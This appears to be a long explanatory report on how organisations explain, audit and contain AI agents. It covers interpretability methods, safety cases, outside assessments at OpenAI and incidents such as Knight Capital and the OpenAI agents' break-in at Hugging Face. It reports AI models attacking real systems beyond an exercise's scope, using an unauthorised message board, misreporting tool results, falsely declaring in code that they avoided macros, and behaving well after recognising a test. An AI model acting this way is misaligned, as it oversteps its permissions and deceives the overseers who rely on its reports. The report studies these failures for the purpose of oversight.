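Clearer signs that the systems were real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise covered that company. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The two models therefore need different repairs. Clearer limits on what the exercise covered might have stopped Opus 4.7, but a few more hints that the internet was real would probably not have stopped Mythos 5.

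Models may be writing down less of their important reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, thinks this makes it more urgent to examine what happens inside the model.

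### Features and graphs

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers that a model computes between the words it receives and the words it produces. Anyone with access to the model can record them, but people can't interpret the raw numbers. Reading one neuron (one number in the list) at a time doesn't help much. A network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them, which researchers call superposition. As a result, most neurons respond to many unrelated things.

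A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the jumble. Researchers collect activations from a large amount of text and train the autoencoder to rebuild each one as a sum:

activation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a pattern of numbers, called a feature, and each *a* is the strength of that feature at one point in the text. Training adjusts the features so that the sum comes close to the original activation while nearly every *a* is zero. Nobody chooses the concepts in advance, so after training a person or another language model reads the passages where a feature is strongest and labels it. Amodei mentions a feature for hedging or hesitating and another for kinds of music that express discontent.

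Researchers can also test a feature's effect by strengthening it. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But the list of features is far from complete. Amodei says that Anthropic found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If a cause lies in a concept that the autoencoder has missed, researchers won't find it among the features.

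In the case of the rigged tool, a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result, and another for "ends in 91" was active while the model was processing the problem, before it called the tool. This makes it unlikely that the model overlooked the tool's result, but a list of active features doesn't show which of them produced the answer.

Attribution graphs estimate how strongly each feature in a model affected later features and the final words. The researcher supplies one prompt, the model's response and a trained autoencoder. The method then estimates the effects using gradients, which measure how much a small change in one quantity would change another. A graph of the strongest effects shows a route from input to output. In Amodei's example, a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for "Dallas" activates one for "Texas", which combines with one for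 "capital" to produce "Austin".

The graph for the misreported tool result had two routes to the answer, one from the result itself and a stronger one from a number the model had worked out before using the tool. The chain of thought left out both the earlier number and its greater influence on the answer. A developer could respond by training the model on more cases in which the tool's result differs from the model's own estimate.

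### Turning activations into sentences

Features and graphs take an expert to read. Two newer methods train language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study that researchers have trained to answer questions about its activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" and put a row of question marks in front of it as placeholders. They then run the oracle on this text and, after its second layer, add the recorded activations to the oracle's own numbers at the placeholders:

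h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here *h* is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and *v* is the activation from the model under study. The double bars mean the overall size of a list of numbers, so the formula scales *v* to the size of *h* before adding it. The oracle then runs as usual and writes an answer.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples whose answers they already knew. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about hidden instructions, such as an order to talk like a pirate, using only activations from the conversation. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text's language, its tone or whether a statement in it was true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones whose activations it received. The researchers could produce any number of these last examples from ordinary text, because the answers are already in it.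 Training an oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model took ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

Oracles are attractive because an investigator can ask them almost anything. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in a test or in real use. The researchers compared how strongly the oracle favoured each word, and they presented the options in both orders because an oracle may favour whichever comes last.

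With the misreported tool, an investigator could give an oracle the activations from just before the answer and ask whether the model was treating the tool's result as wrong. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from the text alone. The oracle might therefore say "yes" because it had recovered the problem, done the sum itself and correctly found that 492 was wrong, whatever the original model had computed.

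An oracle also answers only what someone thinks to ask. Natural-language autoencoders, the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed, need no question. They consist of two further copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average of

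‖h − R(z)‖²

where *h* is the activation, *z* is the text and R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by comparing its attempts with the originals. The verbaliser learns by trial and error: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that led to a better reconstruction.

If researchers start with plain copies, the verbaliser writes nonsense, so they first train both copies on another model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This alone lets the reconstructor recover 30% to 40% of the variation between activations, and full training raises the figure to 60% to 80%. A penalty also makes the verbaliser less likely to drift into a code that only the reconstructor could use.

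The training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, and they sometimes mention details that the original text doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several neighbouring words and give little weight to single claims.

Read in this way, the descriptions of the misreported tool suggested that the model had worked out 491 early and returned to that number when it answered. The attribution graph then supported this hypothesis. The descriptions also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect, but only as the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the mismatch as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone. That reading is reasonable, but it relies on a few mentions at a single point.

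Together, these methods could trace the error from the first calculation to the misleading answer, but none would reveal that somebody had rigged the tool. An investigator would have to test the tool to find that out. Similarly, SaaStr's more useful explanation of the Replit deletion came from looking at how the databases were arranged.

### How laboratories use the tools before release

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes how the company tested the model, reports that the company tried activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools in its safety assessment. The case of the misreported tool shows how such an investigation can proceed. An automated test found strange behaviour, a natural-language autoencoder suggested a cause, and researchers checked that cause with an attribution graph, which can take more work.

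The same approach sometimes helps developers trace an error to the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to people who had written only in English. In the Russian case, descriptions of the activations indicated that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. Researchers wondered whether the training data paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and when they searched for such pairs, they found them. LIME could have shown which words in a prompt made a Russian reply more likely, but it couldn't have suggested the fault in the data that a developer would have to repair.

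Laboratories also use these tools to judge their other tests. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and testers watch whether it blackmails him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so. The descriptions of its activations suggested that the scenario might be a test, although its written reasoning never did. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is poor evidence of how it will behave with real users.

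Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happens by taking 50 random points from each of the model's transcripts and generating a description of each point. A second model then flagged any description that referred to a test. For comparison, they did the same with 50 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic. The procedure flagged two of these, both conversations about designing tests. Anthropic found a related problem in training records for another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told to avoid macros, which are small stored programs, but it used one and added a line to its code declaring that it hadn't. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading whoever was grading the work, but its written reasoning did not.

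Only someone with access to a model's activations can do any of this. Developers have that access, and so do people who run models with public weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained autoencoders for some of these public models. A firm that rents a closed model over the internet usually can't see its activations. It can vary the inputs and read whatever reasoning the developer chooses to show, but it depends on the developer for any deeper analysis.

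Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks. The team now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't write down and tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause. These aims are narrower, but closer to what an organisation needs after an error.

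Even so, these tools mostly explain behaviour that somebody has already observed. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as the attacks on real systems. It had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted limits, so before release there was no transcript of the failure for the tools to explain.

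## The case for relying on tests, records and audits

An organisation can also answer for a system without understanding how it works inside. It can test the system, keep records of what the system does, and let people who didn't build it check the tests and the records. Engineers, accountants and doctors have worked this way for a long time.

### Trust without a known mechanism

The philosopher Alex John London defends this approach for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody fully understands why lithium steadies people with bipolar disorder. Doctors used both because they had evidence that the drugs worked. But when doctors have relied on plausible theories about the body, they have sometimes chosen treatments that did no good. London concludes that doctors should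 ask for strong evidence that a diagnostic system is accurate in a specific use, and shouldn't insist on an explanation if that would mean using a less accurate system.

The accuracy test that missed the fault in the asthma rule used old records. A trial in which the model chose whom to admit would have exposed it, since asthma patients would have done badly without intensive care. Such a trial could harm patients, so a hospital would have to start with few of them and let doctors overrule the model.

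The comparison with drugs has another weakness. This year's aspirin works like last year's, whereas a learning system may have changed since its trial.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) makes a legal version of the argument. It argues that publishing a system's code is often neither necessary nor enough to show that a decision was fair. A loan applicant also needs to know that the lender fixed its rule before seeing her case and applied the same rule to everyone, a property the paper calls procedural regularity.

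Cryptography can help prove this even if the rule stays secret. Suppose a lender runs its model file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string on 1 March. Changing one number in the model would change the string, and nobody can feasibly build a second model that gives the same one. If an applicant sues in June, the court can hash the model the lender hands over and check that the string matches the one from March. The lender can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that this model produced the applicant's score without revealing the model.

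A lender could still commit to a bad rule and follow it perfectly. If it retrains its model every night, it also needs a new hash each time and must record which version handled each case.

Test results also lose their value if a developer has trained its model on the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes some precautions. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, runs its AILuminate benchmark privately and keeps spare questions to rotate in. Researchers at Google DeepMind describe a test in which Google couldn't see the evaluator's questions. Keeping questions secret prevents developers from training on them, but it doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 apparently did in the blackmail scenario.

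### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Other people can judge a test only if they know which version of the system the testers examined, on what data and for what purpose. Developers commonly use three kinds of document to record this information.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, proposed describing datasets in datasheets like those that manufacturers supply with electronic parts. In a datasheet, the makers of a dataset explain why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, how they distribute it and who maintains it. A note that someone had entered normal heart rates as zero, for example, would have spared Caruana's team having to infer this from the shape of a graph.

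A model card describes a trained model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues ask developers to state the version, the intended uses, the training and test data, the performance measures, and any ethical concerns and caveats. They also ask for results broken down by group, because an average can hide poor performance on a small group. For example, a model that is right for 70% of a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, and for 97.8% of everyone else, has an overall accuracy of 95%.

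A system card covers a whole product, including the filters and permissions around the model. AI companies usually publish one when they release a major model, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6. There is no standard list of contents, so the developer largely decides what to report.

A model card can't describe how each customer will install the model. Lemkin's test and live databases were the same one, and no card for the model behind Replit's agent could have included that fact. The company that connects a model to real data has to document how it did so.

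### Review inside the organisation

Documents are of little use unless somebody checks them. Raji, Smart and colleagues set out a procedure for this in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). Their auditors work for the company but not for the team that built the system, and they go through five stages before release:

1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the system is for, which principles the company has promised to follow, and what harm the system might do.
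2. Mapping: they find out who built each part and whom it could affect, and interview some of those people.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the design documents, datasheets and model cards, and note any that are missing.
4. Testing: they try the system against the harms they listed.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles, and the company decides whether to release, repair or abandon the system.

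The auditors keep a document from each stage, so someone investigating a failure two years later can see whether they considered that risk and what they thought of it.

*Beyond Explainability*, a 2018 guide, extends review past a model's release. Burt, Shirrell and colleagues wrote it for Immuta, a company that sells data-management software, and the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit. It is based on the Federal Reserve's guidance for banks, which calls for "effective challenge" from people other than a model's developers. Separate data scientists and lawyers should check the developers' work, and auditors should question the assumptions again at least every six months. The data scientists who review one project should build models on others, so that expertise doesn't collect in one team.

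In their checklist, Burt and colleagues ask whether the developers can recreate the model as it was on its first day of use, how the reviewers will hear of it if the model changes after approval, and whether the auditors have the authority to switch it off. They also want every alert from the monitoring software kept, so that auditors can see who responded to it and how.

They would adjust all this to the stakes, with far less review for film recommendations than for medical software. They also say that nobody can ever certify a model as free of risk. Even so, an audit timetable made for banks is slow for a system that keeps learning. A model retrained every night goes through about 180 versions between six-monthly audits.

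### What an action record contains

Reviewers of an agent need to know what it did as well as how good its model is. An action record should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct one action. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, recommend most of the fields in this table. In the invented example, an airline's agent receives a request to cancel a flight.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
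| Identifier | Action 8841 |
| Request | "Please cancel my flight on Friday", from a logged-in customer |
| Permission | May change this customer's own travel until the chat ends |
| Policy | The airline's cancellation rules, version 12 |
| Versions | The model, and the software that connects it to the booking system |
| Tool call and time | The exact command sent to the booking system, at 14:02:07 |
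| Data | The booking that the agent read and changed, with its earlier contents |
| Checks | What checked the command, on what evidence, and with what result |
| People | Anyone who approved the action, overrode a check or took over the case |

The booking's earlier contents are an addition to Shi and DiFranzo's list. Without them, staff might know that the agent had made a mistake but be unable to restore the booking.

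Suppose the booking also covered the customer's sister, who arrives at the airport and finds that she has no seat. The record shows that the permission covered only the customer's own travel, that the command cancelled the whole booking, and that the check compared only the booking number. The airline can repair the check that afternoon without knowing why the model chose that command, although it might want to find out if the same thing kept happening.

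The software around the agent should write the record, because the agent's own summary may be wrong, just as Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback. The record should also be hard to alter unnoticed. One way to do this is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one. Anyone who changes an old entry must then change every later one, and an auditor who kept a copy of the latest hash will notice.

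Fuller records are not always better, because they can contain passwords, private messages and a detailed history of what employees did all day. Shi and DiFranzo suggest keeping one record but giving people different views of it. A developer would see every step, while the sister would see only the action that affected her, the airline's reason for it and how to have it corrected. Some laws, such as the EU's AI Act, require record-keeping in its own right.

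### Approving changes to a system that keeps changing

A company that makes a significant change to an approved medical device normally has to apply again to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This doesn't suit software that its maker wants to retrain often, so the FDA lets companies submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

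For example, the maker of software that finds pneumonia on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. The plan would specify how many new images the maker must test the software on and the lowest acceptable detection rate, on old scanners as well as new ones. If a retrained version passes, the maker can release it. If the maker later wants the software to find broken ribs too, it has to apply again, because the plan doesn't cover that.

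This works when a company chooses each change. Some agents propose their own, for instance by rewriting their instructions or memory after a task. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, suggests a procedure for deciding which of these changes to keep:

1. Freeze the proposed update so that it can't change during testing.
2. Compare it with the current version on fresh tasks that played no part in creating it.
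3. Require a worthwhile improvement, of a size fixed in advance, on at least one main goal.
4. Check that other important abilities haven't fallen too far below those of a fixed earlier version.
5. Reject the update if it breaks any firm limit, such as a restriction on which tools the agent may use.
6. Try it on a small share of the work before adopting it for good.

Comparing each update with a fixed earlier version guards against slow decline. If each update were allowed to score two points lower than the one before, ten updates could lower the score by 20 points without any of them failing the test.

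The comparison also needs a grader, which is often another model and may be too generous. An update might teach the agent to write in a style that the grader likes without making its work any better. Lonkar therefore takes a second sample of tasks and scores it twice, once with the usual grader and once with a more careful method, such as a panel of people. The evidence for an improvement is then

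lower bound = d − √(2 ln(1/e)/n) − w − √(8 ln(1/e)/m)

Here *d* is the average improvement according to the usual grader on *n* tasks, and *w* is the average amount by which that grader overstates the improvement on the *m* tasks scored twice. Scores run from 0 to 1. The square roots allow for chance, and *e* is the probability of error that the procedure accepts for each of them. To keep the total risk below α however many updates the agent proposes, Lonkar sets

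e = 3α / (π² j² R)

for update number *j* with *R* tests. Later updates get a smaller *e* and so need more evidence.

For the first update, three tests and a total risk of 5% make *e* about 0.005. Suppose the required improvement is 0.05, and the usual grader reports an improvement of 0.25 but overstates it by 0.10. With 20,000 tasks in each sample, the lower bound is 0.25 − 0.023 − 0.10 − 0.046 = 0.081, so the update passes. With 5,000 tasks in each, the lower bound is 0.012, so the agent keeps its old version until somebody collects more evidence.

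In November 2026, Lonkar tested the procedure in a simulation. Each campaign contained ten updates, each equally likely to be good (a true improvement of 0.25) or harmful (a loss of 0.10). The required improvement was 0.05. He ran 3,000 campaigns for each combination of three sample sizes and three levels of generosity in the grader. He compared his rule with one that left out the correction for generosity.

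With the correction, no harmful update passed in any of the nine combinations. The simpler rule, which lacks the correction, still rejected harmful updates when the grader was too generous by 0.10, because they then looked as if they made no difference. When the grader was too generous by 0.25, the same updates looked like improvements of 0.15, and the simpler rule accepted at least one in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. About three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful updates by chance, so the rule probably accepted a harmful update in every campaign that had one.

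With samples of 5,000, Lonkar's corrected rule accepted only 53% to 76% of the good updates, while the simpler rule accepted them all. His formulas suggest that reliably recognising an improvement 0.1 above the threshold takes 84,564 tasks per test for the first update and 231,929 for the hundredth. About four-fifths of these tasks need the careful scoring. These are cautious estimates, and better statistical methods might reduce them, but few companies could have people grade so much work each time an agent rewrites one of its own notes.

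Lonkar also deliberately violated one of his assumptions. The grader scored too high by 0.25 on the real test but by only 0.05 on the tasks used to measure this error. A harmful update then looked like an improvement of 0.10 even after the correction, and the rule accepted at least one harmful update in every campaign. A company could make this mistake by measuring the error on easy tasks, where the grader rarely disagrees with careful human scoring. The whole study is a simulation with invented effects, so it shows that the arithmetic works but not that the procedure would help a real agent.

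### Safety cases

A safety case presents all this evidence to whoever must decide whether it is good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced AI systems use them to explain why a system is safe enough to build or release.

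A safety case has a claim, some evidence, and an argument that connects them. The claim might be that a lift can safely carry eight people, and the evidence might be a test in which a sample of its cable held ten times their weight. The argument has to show that the sample is like the cable in the shaft and that the lift is unlikely to fall for some other reason. If the argument is weak, even sound evidence won't support the claim.

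OpenAI took up the idea after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

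A Chinese news report on the proposal, by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives many of the details. They fit the standard form if the claim is that a training run can continue without the model doing serious harm outside it:

| Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training doesn't teach the model to misbehave | Reviews of the training data, repairs to tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and checks for changed behaviour when it recognises a test |
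| A model that misbehaves can't get out | Repeated attempts by testers to break the containment |
| Somebody will notice and stop it | The share of known kinds of misbehaviour that monitors catch, and an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time |

The case is much stronger if the three safeguards fail independently. If they do, and each fails once in 100 dangerous situations, all three will fail together once in a million. But if a model clever enough to get through the containment can usually deceive the monitors too, the chance might be closer to one in 10,000, though the evidence for each safeguard on its own would look the same. The monitoring evidence also covers only misbehaviour that somebody has already thought of.

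OpenAI's proposal is meant to make people look for such gaps. According to 卜, someone from another team must write a dissenting report, and the training team must reply to it. Several senior managers then review the case, and each can veto the run. If someone finds a new problem that undermines the argument, such as a flaw in the containment, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect at once. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misbehaving model so that they can remove its effects.

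OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of use. The people who write the dissent and hold the vetoes still work for OpenAI, and a delay costs the company money.

### The outside assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI had used outside testers for years. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes their job as confirming the company's claims about important safety matters or adding evidence to them. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then published four areas and seven principles for such work, including time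 for OpenAI to fix problems before assessors publish them.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises what each will do, and the blogger who writes as thezvi quotes many of the terms:

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
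| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including anything its own tests missed | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, and no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and repair faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

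Depending on the task, assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, and can talk to the researchers responsible. Customers and ordinary outside testers get far less access. Apollo Research will use this access to check four claims of the kind a safety case makes: that training didn't reward subversion, that hard tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

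Critics say this is much less than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the assessors have to tell the company before having a substantive conversation with that employee. Thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge.

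Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compares the terms of the assessment with a standard that METR set out in October. METR wanted outside investigators to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, and the fired researchers are also in a dispute with it, but the main limits on the assessment appear in terms that OpenAI and the assessors published.

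OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful because readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

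Limits on auditors' conversations with employees are a serious problem. Auditors who see only what a company selects can report accurately on that material and still know little about the rest, like a lender that never learns about the applicants it refused. Employees can tell them where else to look, which is why Von Arx thinks interviews help assessors find their blind spots.

More access would also give auditors more to read. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports often missed key details, were wrong or were too confident. Auditors can check a random sample by hand, but if a system produces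 records faster than people can read them, its audit may depend on another system that few people check.

### What developers publish about their agents

Customers have none of this access, and neither do people harmed by someone else's agent. Both depend on what developers make public. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents to see whether a reader could tell from each one how the agent acts and what happens when something goes wrong. The documents were 46 research papers and 17 others, including technical manuals and governance frameworks.

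| Feature | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces of its actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| A stopping point before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A route to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

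Some rows add up to 62 because a feature didn't apply to one document. The standard for "clear" was fairly strict. Retrying a failed task didn't count as recovery, and a feedback form didn't count as a route to challenge unless the document described who would review the complaint. The one clear route to challenge came from a paper about designing AI systems that people can contest, not a description of a working agent.

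Shi and DiFranzo argue that a company can substitute detailed traces for accountability. The company can show exactly which command cancelled the sister's seat, even though she has nobody to complain to and the airline has no way to restore the booking.

The review measures only what documents describe. A developer may have a good recovery procedure that it has never published, and there is little reason to discuss complaints in a paper about a new way of testing agents. The non-research documents showed the same pattern, with clear traces in nine of the 17, recovery in none and a route to challenge in one, but that is a small group. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents rich in technical detail, and one person did most of the classifying without an independent check. Changing a few classifications would probably still leave a large gap between 37 and 2, but these figures can't show how many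 agents in use lack a means of recovery.

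## The case for planning on failures nobody notices

Tests, records and audits make failures rarer, but a busy system can still produce many that nobody sees. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and gets one in 1,000 harmfully wrong, and that checks catch 99% of those errors. The number that get through is

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1 per day,

or about 37 a year. Better checks would lower that number, but giving the agent more work would raise it again.

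An organisation that expects some failures to get past every check can decide beforehand how it will notice, stop, disclose and repair them. Ordinary incident plans start from an alarm, but an undetected failure may set off no alarm, or one that nobody understands. The plan therefore also has to cover how else the organisation might find out, such as through an outsider's complaint. Deciding this beforehand helps because the person who first sees a problem often doesn't know who owns the system or whether she may switch it off.

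### Perrow and the high-reliability researchers

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was escaping. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Another instrument seemed to show that there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply and the core overheated.

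Perrow blamed the way such small faults combine. A system is complex, in his sense, if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't see at the time. It is tightly coupled if each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack for anyone to pause or improvise. He sorted organisations and technologies by both properties:

| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
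|---|---|---|
| Simple | Post office | Dam |
| Complex | University | Nuclear plant |

A university has many unexpected interactions, such as between a timetable change and a visa rule, but people usually have days to sort them out, whereas at a nuclear plant they may have minutes. Perrow called accidents in systems like nuclear plants "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

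Extra safety devices don't fully solve the problem, since each adds parts that can interact with the rest. Perrow also doubted that any organisation could run a complex, tightly coupled system well, because complexity needs people on the spot who are free to investigate, and tight coupling needs everybody to follow a set procedure at once. He thought societies should give up nuclear power.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company, which they called high-reliability organisations because all three ran dangerous operations with very few serious accidents. On a carrier, authority follows rank in quiet periods. During busy flight operations, it moves to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop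 a landing. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who later developed these ideas, describe a seaman who reported losing a tool on the deck, where it could have wrecked an engine. The crew sent all airborne aircraft to land elsewhere until somebody found the tool. The next day the seaman's commanders held a ceremony to commend him.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons, where he would have expected to find high reliability if it existed anywhere. He found a series of near misses that officials had reasons to play down, so their organisations learned less than they could have. Sagan concluded that Perrow had the stronger case, although none of the near misses had started a war.

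Perrow's description fits agents when many of them share tools and act within seconds, but not a loan model whose scores wait overnight for a clerk. The Berkeley research describes habits worth copying, such as rewarding people who report their own mistakes, but carrier crews practise constantly on equipment they know well. If a company changes its agent's model every few months, its staff will often be responding to a system they barely know.

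### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of the trading in American listed shares, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its order-routing software. The software followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, but it acted faster than anyone could check. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs what Knight's staff saw and did.

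Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the part of that code that counted how much of an order was complete, and it never retested the rest of the function. In late July 2012, a technician installed software to replace the old function on seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight didn't require a second person to check the installation.

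At 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight started emailing a group of employees about an error that mentioned the old function. It had sent 97 of these emails by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them.

When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Senior staff soon saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that would stop trading. The account also collected positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the positions came from. Staff searched for the cause while the system went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made the old function run on those servers too.

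By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 customer orders had turned into more than four million trades. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. If it had built up evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million, and staff could have done that without knowing the cause. Knight had no procedures for such an incident. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

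### OpenAI's eight weeks

Knight's staff knew within minutes of the opening that something was wrong. OpenAI first saw irregular behaviour about eight weeks before it discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during security tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds the decision of 27 June.

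| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance of this did not become apparent to the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
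| 5 July | The agents' activity had put an internal service out of action | The security team rebuilt the service, and security tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Nobody noticed the main attack on Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert reported unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests and investigating |
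| 20 July | Evidence connected the agents to the break-in | OpenAI publicly disclosed its part the next day |

People did respond to several of these signs, but they treated each one separately. In early July they repaired a broken service without recognising that the more serious problem was the behaviour of the agents that broke it.

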